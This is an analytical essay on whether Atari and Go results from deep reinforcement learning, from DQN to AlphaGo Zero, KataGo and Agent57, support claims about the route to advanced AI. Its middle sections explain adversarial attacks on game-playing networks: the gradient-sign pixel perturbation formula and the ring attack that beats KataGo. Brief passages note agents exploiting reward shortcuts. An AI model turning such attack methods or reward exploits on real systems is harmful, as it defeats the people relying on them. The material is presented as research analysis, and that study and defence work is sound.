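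The experiment on Montezuma's Revenge compared a modified DQN with and without the exploration bonus. Both versions also learned partly from the total reward the program went on to collect, which carries information about a late reward back to early actions faster, so the comparison isolates the effect of the bonus. The program left most of the level unexplored without the bonus, but with it learned within 50 million frames, or about 231 hours of play, to pass consistently through 15 of the 24 rooms. One run reached a steady 6,600 points by 100 million frames, half the number used to train DQN in 2015. HyperAI lists the method at 3,459 points, which is 79% of the professional tester's score and just above the 75% that DeepMind had treated as comparable to a human.

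The bonus also helped on other games, but it didn't eliminate failures. The team added it to A3C, another DeepMind learning method, and tested A3C with and without it on 60 games. With the bonus, the number of games on which the program failed to do clearly better than random play fell from 15 to 10.

This is the most informative experiment on the question. A program of the same general kind as DQN went from reaching almost none of the level to reaching most of it, without any added knowledge of keys or planning mechanism. By January 2017 Brundage was 70% confident that a program would play this game at a superhuman level within the year.

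### How the game fell

The pseudo-count needed a good model of the screens and was delicate to train. A follow-up, *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), notes that the theory requires the model to learn more slowly over time. In October 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI introduced random network distillation, which avoids estimating probabilities. One neural network, with random settings that never change, turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The second network's error is larger on screens unlike those it has trained on, so the size of the error can serve as the bonus.

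A month later, Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber AI Labs announced Go-Explore, which dealt with another weakness. A program that gets a bonus for novelty may reach a promising place, use up the bonus on the way, and then get no reward for returning. Go-Explore kept an archive of the places it had reached, storing each as a coarse, shrunken image. It picked one, returned to it by restoring a saved state of the game, and explored from there with random moves. It updated the archive whenever it found a new place or a better route to an old one. In a second stage, it trained a neural network to reproduce the best routes when the game varied slightly. A version published in 2021 could also return to a place by playing its way there.

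| Method | Result at Montezuma's Revenge | Saved game states | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-count bonus (2016) | 15 of 24 rooms; 3,459 points | No | None |
| Training from one demonstration, OpenAI (2018) | 74,500 points | Yes | One recorded human game |
| Random network distillation (2018) | About 8,150 points on average | No | None |
| Go-Explore, general version (2018) | Over 43,000 points on average | Yes, while exploring | None |
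| Go-Explore with game knowledge (2018) | Over 650,000 points on average | Yes, while exploring | Code that picked out the explorer's position, the room and the keys |
| Agent57 (2020) | Above the human baseline | No | None |

Restoring a saved state removes much of the difficulty. The chain in the first room is hard because one wrong move sends the explorer back to the start, but a program that can resume after the ninth correct step only has to find the tenth. Robots and doctors can't return to a saved state. The largest scores in the table are therefore poor evidence against the sceptics, and the more modest scores from random network distillation and Agent57 are better evidence. Even these took an enormous amount of play, with random network distillation using nearly two billion frames, or over a year of continuous play.

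DeepMind's Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement-learning program to beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the benchmark, a result that was also relevant to the forecasts in AI Impacts' survey. It combined two novelty bonuses. One came from random network distillation and faded over the course of training. The other compared the current situation with earlier ones in the same game, so the program still earned a bonus for moving on through familiar rooms. Agent57 learned some strategies that mostly explored and others that mostly collected points, and a "meta-controller" chose among them based on how well each had been doing.

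The meta-controller also adjusted how much weight Agent57 gave to distant rewards. This mattered for Skiing and Solaris, where working out which earlier actions had earned a reward was harder than finding one. At the fifth percentile of games, Agent57 scored about 117% on the human scale.

Later work made the counting simpler. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assigns a random +1 or −1 to a screen at each visit and trains a network to predict the average. After n visits, the square of that average has an expected value of 1/n, so the program can estimate the number of visits from the network's output. The method did well at Montezuma's Revenge with "sticky actions", meaning that the game sometimes repeats the previous move whatever the program chooses, so a program can't succeed by memorising one exact sequence of moves.

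### A missing faculty or a missing method?

DQN scored zero mainly because it lacked an exploration method. Adding a bonus for novelty was enough to get a similar program through most of the first level, and later programs using such bonuses beat the human baseline without demonstrations or saved states. Anyone who had become less confident in the route claim because of DQN's zero should have regained most of that confidence by the end of 2018.

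The sceptical description of DQN was still correct, and it also fits the programs that succeeded. None of them had a concept of what a key is for. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an example. Its exploring program found a previously unknown bug in one room, where jumping from a rope onto the skull's platform uses up a key and gives a reward. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the program could fetch it and repeat the trick for ever without leaving the level. A human player who wanted a high score might do the same, but would know that the trick had nothing to do with opening doors.

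Montezuma's Revenge was a poor test of the ability sceptics had in mind, because its pyramid has a limited number of rooms and a program could beat the game by visiting everything. Puigdomènech and colleagues point out that on a busy city street, a program that treats every small visual change as new could collect bonuses by standing still. Agent57 avoids this by focusing on things its own actions affect, but a city has a great many of those too. In such places a learner needs some idea of what is worth trying, and Agent57 did not resolve that part of the objection.

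A limit on practice makes the game a better test. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a January 2020 question on the forecasting site Metaculus, required a program to explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play, among other conditions. The 2016 program had needed more than 200 hours to explore 15. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wrote the question, co-founded both Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute.

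Large language models acquire the knowledge that DQN lacked from text, since people have written a good deal about keys and doors, but at first this did not help much. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on seven Atari games with sparse rewards, without training it on them. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model correctly identified fetching the key as the goal but could not carry out the moves. It scored 0, the same as DQN, against 4,753 for a human. Knowing what a key is for was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success at this game.

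By late 2026 language models were also carrying out long plans. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a notoriously hard dungeon game in which the player must bring an amulet up from the depths and death is permanent. The model won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. It had plenty of help, including access to the game's source code, but it wrote its own tools for playing and keeping notes.

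The games in ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar, so it is less of a worry that a model might look up the answers. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model, when allowed to keep its earlier reasoning, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A program that explored by trying everything could hardly use so few actions.

These results are strong evidence that neural networks can form sub-goals and use general knowledge to choose what to try. They are weaker evidence about whether networks can manage the hand-eye coordination that Montezuma's Revenge requires, which is where GPT-4o failed, because NetHack and ARC-AGI-3 are both turn-based.

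## Had the programs learned concepts, or patterns that break when the game changes?

A program that has returned a ball thousands of times may have learned how balls bounce, or only which joystick movements tend to raise the score on which screens. In her January 2017 essay on performance trends, Constantin concluded from a video of a program playing Breakout that it had learned only the movements. The program had found the game's best strategy, digging a tunnel through the bricks and sending the ball behind the wall, but its bat moved in erratic jerks. If it knew the law of reflection, she reasoned, it would put the bat near where the ball was going to land. She called this "creative" but not "conceptual" learning. She saw the same thing in a Pong program that beat the game's built-in opponent, and thought AlphaGo's unusual moves fitted the pattern too.

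The jerky movement is weaker evidence than it looks. The program earned points for returning the ball and lost none for unnecessary movement. While the ball is far away, the bat can move left, move right or stay put and still reach the ball in time, so all three actions have nearly the same value. A program that could predict exactly where the ball would land might move just as jerkily. A better test is to change the game so that a program that has learned the rule will behave differently from one that has learned a habit.

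### From percepts to predicate logic

A month later, in an essay called *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, Constantin gave a more general reason to doubt the route claim. The argument has six steps:

1. Human-level intelligence includes reasoning with general claims such as "All men are mortal". This takes predicate logic, which has the expressions "for all" and "there exists". Propositional logic has only "and", "or" and "not", so it can say that Socrates is mortal and Plato is mortal, but not that all men are.
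2. To learn about "all men" from data, a learner has to settle what counts as a man. If today's images are 64 by 64 pixels and tomorrow's are 128 by 128, the category must still pick out the same men. Constantin calls a category that survives such a change a concept. A percept is only a cluster of data points that resemble each other.
3. Nobody knows a general and consistent way to assign probabilities to statements in predicate logic.
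4. A neural network is a simplified probabilistic model. A full model would keep a probability for every possible setting of the network's connections, while ordinary training finds a single most probable setting.
5. So if researchers can't solve the problem with probabilistic models in general, they can't solve it with neural networks either.
6. Networks are unlikely to hit on a solution by themselves, without researchers who understand how concepts work.

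She did not think general AI was impossible, but she wrote, "I don't think we're done". She concluded that if general AI arrived within the next hundred years or so, it would come from a conceptual breakthrough, not just from enlarging and adjusting the existing methods.

The first two steps are reasonable, but the third requires more than people can do. People often use general claims without holding consistent probabilities for them. Constantin herself cites the psychologist Jean Piaget's view that deductive reasoning only comes in adolescence, and children can do a great deal before then. A general AI would only need to handle "all men" about as well as a person does.

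The fifth step confuses what researchers know how to design with what a network can learn. It also doesn't account for the fact that a restricted kind of model can be easier to work with than the general kind, a gap Constantin acknowledged. One of her readers, Thomas Colthurst, gave the example of message passing, a standard method of calculating probabilities that provably works in networks without loops but not in probabilistic models generally. She replied that she would have to learn more about this.

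That leaves the sixth step to carry most of the weight. Constantin supported it with two comparisons. Convolutional networks, the type that DQN and AlphaGo used, work well on images partly because their designers already knew something about vision. And in drug discovery, larger screening programmes have not reliably produced more successful drugs. There is an obvious counterexample, though. Evolution produced brains that use concepts, and it had no understanding of anything. (It also took hundreds of millions of years, so the example shows that the thing is possible and not that it is quick.)

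A reply on LessWrong that spring made a different objection. Constantin had shown that researchers could not write down what a concept is, but she had offered no evidence about what networks represent. The reply asked what she would expect to see if networks did learn concepts unaided, and gave three results that ought to surprise her:

- A network that generated pictures of faces had an internal direction for "glasses". Researchers found it by averaging the network's codes for faces that wore them, and could then add glasses to another face without changing the rest.
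- A second image network, trained on flat pictures of faces, came to use one of its internal variables for rotation, although nobody had told it about a third dimension.
- OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and a single unit inside it turned out to track whether the review was favourable.

The reply also proposed deciding in advance which tasks require concepts, so that nobody could redefine the word after a network had solved them. Another commenter was less impressed, since a review's sentiment obviously helps to predict its wording. Constantin could have called all three results high-level percepts. She had already said that her earlier attempts to explain concepts had described only high-level percepts. But the distinction would then need a test. Her remark about changing the size of the images suggests altering the picture while keeping the things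 in it the same, and seeing whether the program still works.

### Breakout with the bat moved

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Tom Silver and colleagues, June 2017) reports something close to that test. The researchers, who worked at the Californian AI company Vicarious, trained A3C, a DeepMind learning method, on standard Breakout and then had it play altered versions with no further training. They compared it with their own program, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects (for example, that a ball next to a wall will rebound) and plans backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. The table gives average scores.

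| Altered version | A3C, image only | A3C, image plus object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that keeps reappearing elsewhere | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

In another test, bricks of six colours earned the player a point and bricks of two colours took one away. The team mixed the colours at random during training, and afterwards put all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. A player who had grasped what the colours meant would aim for the good side. The Schema Network did so and averaged 5.8 points. A3C showed no preference and averaged −3.8, or 1.6 with object labels.

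These figures are weaker evidence about deep reinforcement learning than they seem. In the first set of tests, A3C had trained on 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the number DeepMind used for DQN. Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on the standard game, so readers cannot tell how much of its poor performance came from the alterations and how much from its already playing badly. The Schema Network also received a ready-made list of objects and their parts, and it could handle only games in which nothing happens by chance.

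Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, fixed the training problem by using programs, including DQN, that had each trained on 200 million frames of a game. They then changed the games, mostly to make them easier, by overwriting values in the console's memory. For example, the cars stop in Freeway, the ice floes line up and stay still in Frostbite, and the monkeys and their coconuts disappear in Kangaroo.

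About 130 people, recruited online, each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15 more. Their scores rose in the altered versions of 13 of the 15 games, while the programs' scores fell in most of them. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard programs, lost more than half its score on ten games.

The comparison somewhat favours people. They could keep learning while they played the altered game, whereas the programs' networks no longer changed, and as beginners they had plenty of room to improve. The study also measures each player against their own earlier score, so a program's score can fall a lot and still be high. On a larger set of alterations, IMPALA's average stayed above the level of a human expert. But these points don't explain why a program would score lower on an easier version of its game.

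The clearest explanation comes from Pong, where the built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with its bat, so the opponent's position is a good guide to the ball's height. The same group had found earlier that trained programs relied on this cue. When the researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, the programs played worse. Constantin's suspicion about Pong was therefore right, although her evidence was poor. The finding is also a reason to be careful about judging a network by what it seems to attend to, because a standard tool for highlighting the important parts of the screen had marked the ball and both bats.

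But this supports her observation more than her diagnosis that programs fail because they have no notion of an object. If that is the reason, supplying the objects should help a great deal. Blüml and colleagues tested several programs that received objects and their properties instead of pixels. Changes of colour barely affected these programs, but most changes to the gameplay still hurt their performance. The best, which chose its moves with decision trees, kept its performance losses under 30% on nine of the 15 games.

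A simpler explanation is that the training never rewarded the programs more for learning the rule than for learning the shortcut. In ordinary Pong the opponent's bat works as a cue in every game, so a program that relies on it scores as well as one that tracks the ball. More varied training removes only the coincidences that it varies. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on many generated levels with a coin always at the far end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the end of the level.

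### Disturbances too small to see

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, left the game alone and tampered with the picture. They trained networks on Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command, using DQN and two other methods, and then added a small disturbance η to each frame:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

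In the formula, x is the screen, θ is the network's connection weights and y is its output. J measures how far that output is from assigning all probability to the action the network currently favours. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase J. The formula uses only this direction and changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

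Such small changes can matter because their effects can add up across many inputs. The network takes in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If its output were a weighted sum of those numbers, with every weight equal to 1 or −1, changing each number by 0.001 in the right direction would shift the output by about 28.

With ε at 0.001, the networks' scores in many cases fell by half or more. A change that small would be lost if the altered frame were saved as an ordinary image file, which stores brightness in steps of about 0.004. Networks trained with DQN were more vulnerable than the others. Disturbances calculated for one network also harmed others trained separately, though not as much. A second group independently reached the same general result in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017).

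The attacks are weaker evidence about concepts than the altered games, because no ordinary game contains such a disturbance and someone had to calculate it from the network itself or a similar one. Some of the attacks were also less mysterious. One version changed a few pixels a lot, and in Pong it drew a false ball below the real one, which might distract a person too. The experiments do show that a network recognises a ball very differently from a person, and they matter to anyone who plans to use a network where somebody might want it to fail.

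### Why did AlphaGo lose game four?

AlphaGo won its first three games against Lee Sedol but lost the fourth on 13 March 2016 (Fortune, *Striking Back Against the Machine*, 2016). It made a mistake at move 79, immediately after a surprising move by Lee. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that the program's value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% at that point, and that the estimate collapsed only at move 87 (WGBH, *After Three Losses Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer*, 2016).

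After the second game, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that thinking you could spot AlphaGo's mistakes was like thinking you could see an exploitable pattern in share prices. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and he added notes admitting that the loss had at least partly invalidated the post. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to follow, but a few really were stupid. He used the term "Kasparov Window" for the period when a machine is partly superhuman but a person can still learn to exploit its flaws, and said that this window might be wider than he had thought. He added that chess programs had left it years ago.

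One commenter called this nonsense. A bug would mean that the algorithm was not doing what its designers intended, which the commenter thought very unlikely. The commenter argued that Lee had simply played better that day, and that AlphaGo was only somewhat stronger than Lee and played badly once it was losing.

The match score does not help much in choosing between these readings. The table shows how likely a 4–1 result would be if AlphaGo had the same chance of winning every game.

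| AlphaGo's chance of winning each game | Equivalent Elo lead | Chance of a 4–1 win |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 26% |
| 80% | 241 | 41% |
| 95% | 512 | 20% |
| 99% | 798 | 5% |

The result is about equally consistent with a slight lead of 70 points and an enormous one of 512. The value network's error is better evidence, and it supports Yudkowsky. The network's estimate stayed badly wrong for eight moves after the position had turned, which looks like a specific blind spot. Its estimates could be reliable elsewhere. According to a comment in the LessWrong thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, in one game they showed high confidence of victory about half an hour before Lee resigned.

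In June 2016 Aja Huang of DeepMind discussed the mistake in a talk at Leiden. In *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a Go player who posts as wineandgolover reported that the newest version answered Lee's move correctly. Another member's notes on the recording suggest, with question marks, that either the right reply lay too deep for the tree search to find or the value network had trained on too few similar positions. The fix seems to have been mainly more training. Somebody in the audience asked how many more such weaknesses the network had.

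### Superhuman programs that lose to a trick

Six years later, Tony Wang and colleagues found a major weakness in KataGo, the strongest Go program whose code is public (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). KataGo learns by self-play and chooses its moves with tree search, much as AlphaGo Zero did. The team trained a second program, the attacker, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned to beat that opponent rather than to play Go well.

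In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them completely, so a good player must be able to judge which groups are safe. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late. The attack won 97% of games against KataGo set to 4,096 "visits" per move (a measure of how much the program searches), although 64 are enough for superhuman play. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

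Amateurs beat the attacker, so no single scale of strength can describe these results. By the Elo formula, its 97% win rate against KataGo would put it about 600 points above KataGo, which is far stronger than those amateurs. "Superhuman with bugs" describes KataGo accurately, unlike "only somewhat stronger than a person". But Yudkowsky was too optimistic in expecting debugged Go programs within a few years.

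Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three ways of repairing the flaw. The first was to train KataGo on positions from the attack, as its developers had been doing since December 2022. The second was to alternate for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third was to replace the convolutional network with a vision transformer, another type of neural network. After each repair, the team trained new attackers.

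| Defence | Win rate of a new ring attack | Visits per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 version) | 97% | 4,096 |
| Training on attack positions (December 2023 version) | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, with newer attacks added (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks the programs had trained on, and they made new ones harder to find. One new attacker beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096, though training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the nine-round program. Another attacker found a trick that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attacker won 91% of games against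 the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. That would make KataGo's representation of a safe group a percept in Constantin's sense, accurate on the shapes that normally occur and wrong on others that a beginner can understand. The transformer's failure shows that convolution is not the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that only plays against itself may never face an opponent who builds such rings. They also note that people find the defence easy once somebody explains it.

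A human champion does have an advantage that these tests leave out. Nobody can train an attacker on a fixed copy of a champion's brain, and a champion who had lost to the trick once would watch for it in the next game, whereas KataGo's network stays the same until somebody retrains it.

### What the networks represent

Researchers have since gathered a good deal of the evidence requested in the LessWrong reply about what goes on inside networks. A common method is the probe, a small separate model trained to read some fact off a network's internal activity. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, only to predict a legal next move, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A probe could read from the network's activity whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white, with an error rate of about 2%, compared with about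 26% for an untrained network. When the team altered the activity to change a square, the network's predictions changed to match the new board. This showed that the network was using its internal board to make predictions, which the probe alone could not have proved.

That network learned by prediction rather than reinforcement. But AlphaZero learned chess entirely from self-play, and Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes to find many human chess concepts in it, such as which side has more material and whether a king is in danger. These concepts emerged during training. Both results count against Constantin's sixth step, since nobody had worked out how to build the concept of a board or a threatened king into the networks.

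The probe results don't contradict the evidence of brittleness. Probes detect information that a network holds, but it takes a test such as altering the game to show whether the network relies on that information. A network can represent the ball in Pong and still base its moves on the opponent's bat. KataGo can also have a concept of whether a group of stones is safe that works in nearly every game but fails when the group forms a ring.

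DeepMind's AlphaProof provided a direct test of reinforcement learning on predicate logic in 2024. It combined a language model with AlphaZero's style of reinforcement learning and wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which "for all" and "there exists" are ordinary symbols and a computer checks every step. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and later systems have gone much further. Nobody first had to find a consistent way to assign probabilities to general statements. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 also shows that neural networks don't inevitably fail under new rules.

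Constantin had also said that general AI would be very unlikely to arrive without at least minor advances, such as new types of network. That claim has held up better. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, appeared four months after her essay, and programs like DQN did not acquire these abilities just by getting bigger. But researchers still lack the understanding of concepts that she expected them to need first, and networks have made a great deal of progress without it.

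## How much of AlphaGo's strength came from search and a perfect simulator?

AlphaGo's neural networks did not play Go by themselves. They guided a tree search, which relied on the exact rules of the game. This gave sceptics two different arguments against the route claim:

- **The search argument.** Much of AlphaGo's strength came from tree search, a technique older than deep learning, so its victories show less about deep learning than people think.
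- **The simulator argument.** Search and self-play need exact rules, full information and a prompt, clear verdict. Most real tasks lack these, so the method will not carry over to them.

The argument about search concerns what made AlphaGo strong, and readers can test it against the measurements in the papers. The argument about the simulator is a prediction about other tasks, so whether it holds depends on what later programs achieved.

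### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo had two main networks, each of which took a board position as input. The policy network gave each legal move a probability, roughly the chance that a strong player would choose it. The value network estimated the game's outcome on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

Monte Carlo tree search combined them. The current position is the root of a tree, and each branch is a move. For every move the program stores the policy network's probability P, the number of visits N so far, and the average result Q of those visits. It then repeats four steps for as long as it has time:

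1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, follow the most promising move at each position until reaching the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion.** Add a new position there, and use the policy network to give each move from it a probability. AlphaGo did this only once it had followed a branch about 40 times.
3. **Evaluation.** Ask the value network who is winning. Also play the game out to the end with a much cruder move-picker, which needs 2 microseconds a move where the policy network needs 3 milliseconds. This quick playing-out is called a rollout. AlphaGo averaged the two verdicts.
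4. **Backup.** Add the result to the average of every move on the path.

In the selection step, the most promising move a in position s is the one with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

The sum is the total number of visits to all moves b from that position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as a move gets more visits, so the search results eventually matter more than the network's initial rating.

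Here is a small example with invented numbers, three legal moves and c set to 1 (AlphaGo used 5).

| Move | P | Visits | Average result Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The search follows B. Suppose the value network rates the new position at −0.2 and the rollout ends in a loss, which counts as −1. The average of the two is −0.6. B's average, now over six visits, falls from 0.20 to 0.07 and its total falls to 0.24, so the next pass follows A. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a few freak results can distort an average more easily than a visit count.

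### Human games, self-play and hand-made features

The policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs on an internet Go server. It got 57% of them right, compared with 44% for the best earlier network. A copy then trained by playing against earlier versions of itself, and learned to beat the original in more than 80% of games. But the search worked better with the weaker original. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves, whereas self-play had trained the copy to settle on a single best one.

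The value network was harder to train. When it learned from complete human games, it memorised the outcomes and did much worse on new games. The team fixed this by training it on just one position from each of 30 million self-play games.

The networks also received 48 layers of information about each point on the board, including how many stones a move would capture and whether it would win a "ladder", a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board. Brundage pointed out in 2016 that observers often missed such hand-made features, which AlphaGo's search also used. Their effect on the policy network was modest, however. With a policy network that received only the stones and the order of recent moves, AlphaGo still won 34% of games against the version with all 48 layers, a gap of about 115 points by the Elo formula.

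### AlphaGo Zero's loop

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the rollouts and the hand-made features. It had one network, which gave both move probabilities p and a value v, and it learned by repeating a loop:

1. The program plays games against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 passes of tree search, guided by the network.
2. It records what share of the visits each move received. These shares, written π, are usually a better guide to the right move than the network's own probabilities, because the search has looked at what happens next.
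3. When the game ends, it records the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. It adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
5. The improved network guides the next round of search, which produces better values of π to learn from.

In step 4, training reduces the following quantity:

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and the search's, and the third keeps the network's connection weights θ small. Suppose the network gave three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search divided its 1,600 visits into 400, 1,120 and 80, or 25%, 70% and 5%. Training then pushes the network towards the second move. If the network comes to match the search exactly, the second term falls from 1.09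 to 0.75.

New knowledge enters this loop through the rules, which give the search the exact position after each move and the winner of each game. Silver and colleagues replaced the network that generated the games only when a newer one won more than 55% of 400 test games against it. Without the hand-made ladder feature, Zero learned ladders only late in its training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

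### Was it old-fashioned search?

One LessWrong commenter made a version of the search argument in the March 2016 thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. The commenter wrote that DeepMind's program combined several designs, and that its neural networks were like tools that did a lot of low-level work inside a larger system.

DeepMind had already measured what each part of AlphaGo contributed by removing the others. The table gives the results for the single-machine version at five seconds a move. Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program in the test, was rated 1,929.

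| Version | Elo rating | Games won against Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|
| Full AlphaGo | 2,890 | 100% |
| Search without the value network | 2,416 | 98% |
| Search without rollouts | 2,177 | 74% |
| Search without the policy network | 2,077 | 80% |
| Policy network with no search | 1,517 | 8% |
| Search with rollouts and neither network | 1,457 | 5% |

The last two rows show that search alone and the policy network alone were each much weaker than a program already on sale. The combination was far stronger than either. Adding the two networks to plain search gained 1,433 points, and adding the rest of the system to the policy network gained 1,373. Since either half could be credited with nearly all of the improvement, there is no fair way to divide the credit between them.

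Brundage overstated the networks' strength when he wrote that AlphaGo outperformed all existing programs even without tree search. The policy network alone lost 92% of its games against Crazy Stone. He may have been thinking of the version without rollouts, which beat Crazy Stone but still used tree search.

By 2017 the network was much stronger. AlphaGo Zero's network, playing the move it gave the highest probability and using no search, had a rating of 3,055, against 5,185 for the full program. By the Elo formula, that 2,130-point gap implies that the network would win about one game in 211,000 against the full program. Nobody played that many games, so the figure relies on results against programs of intermediate strength. But against AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 graphics processors, the same formula gives the network alone a 37% chance of winning. The 2016 and 2017 rating scales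 nearly agree, as AlphaGo Fan has 3,140 points on one and 3,144 on the other. On that basis, the new network would beat the 2016 version of Crazy Stone in more than 99% of games without search.

This reply to the search argument is weaker than it looks, because the network acquired its skill through search. Each of its training targets came from 1,600 passes through the tree, so removing search after training removes only part of what search contributed. A later result in chess has the same limitation. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network that played at grandmaster level without search, but it had learned from positions that Stockfish, a leading chess program, had evaluated by searching.

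The word "old-fashioned" is harder to defend. Monte Carlo tree search dates from 2006, and after nine years of work by many programmers, the best Go programs using it still played only at the level of strong amateurs. In the Fan Hui match, AlphaGo also evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than IBM's Deep Blue did against the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, because AlphaGo's networks picked better positions to look at.

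In October 2017, in the comments on Yudkowsky's post about AlphaGo Zero, a reader called gjm suspected that the best size for a neural network in a chess program might be zero. Simply counting pieces works well in chess, and fast search finds the tactics. Within two months DeepMind had announced AlphaZero, which, according to *Truth From Zero* (2017), needed only a game's rules and "copious hardware". It beat Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. gjm was impressed but estimated that AlphaZero had some 5,000 times Stockfish's processing power, which might explain the win. In 2020 Stockfish's developers showed that a neural network helps even on ordinary computers, when adding a small one made their program considerably stronger.

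The search argument is therefore right that AlphaGo did not show neural networks working alone. But it is a weak objection to the view that the route to advanced AI is deep learning combined with whatever else helps.

### Music, China and the rules of Go

The simulator argument came up on LessWrong in a March 2016 thread during the Lee Sedol match. One commenter said a friend who had worked on machine composition thought the tools for Go would also suit design tasks such as writing good music. Others objected that a Go program can play millions of games and learn immediately whether it won each one, while people need time to listen to a piece and judge it. Another commenter noted that AlphaGo's method would need millions of random symphonies, each labelled good or bad.

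One reply suggested getting round this by training a second program to predict what people like, using it as the judge, and checking it against real listeners from time to time. In June 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of this kind. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements of which of two short clips looked better. Developers later used the same approach to turn language models into chatbots. Its weakness is that the program being trained may find outputs that the judge rates highly but people would not like.

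In October 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and former professional player of the card game Magic, wrote that Go suited AlphaGo Zero because it has a limited set of moves, no hidden information, no chance and a clear definition of victory. He wondered whether self-play could produce a poker player that nobody could exploit. He wrote, "In some senses I'm super impressed and scared", though in other ways the result seemed "cool but not scary".

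Another commenter, entirelyuseless2, objected that most of what people know comes from other people. Someone who has never been to China can learn about it only from what others have said or written. In Go, everything a player needs is on the board. This is a deeper problem than slow feedback, because self-play can't produce information that the rules don't contain. Language models have since got such information from human writing, as the objection implied they would have to.

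DeepMind did not dispute the basic point. Its paper on AlphaGo Zero describes the method as "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both can see everything. Outside scientists made the argument more often than AI-risk writers did. The computer scientist Satinder Singh, in a commentary with Okun and Jackson that accompanied the 2017 result, expected the learning method to apply to other tasks but called AlphaGo Zero extremely limited in what it knew and could do. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington told Quanta Magazine (2018) that games are "a very, very unusual thing". *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) argues that the hard part is building the search tree, because working out the next position is trivial in chess and extremely hard in real life.

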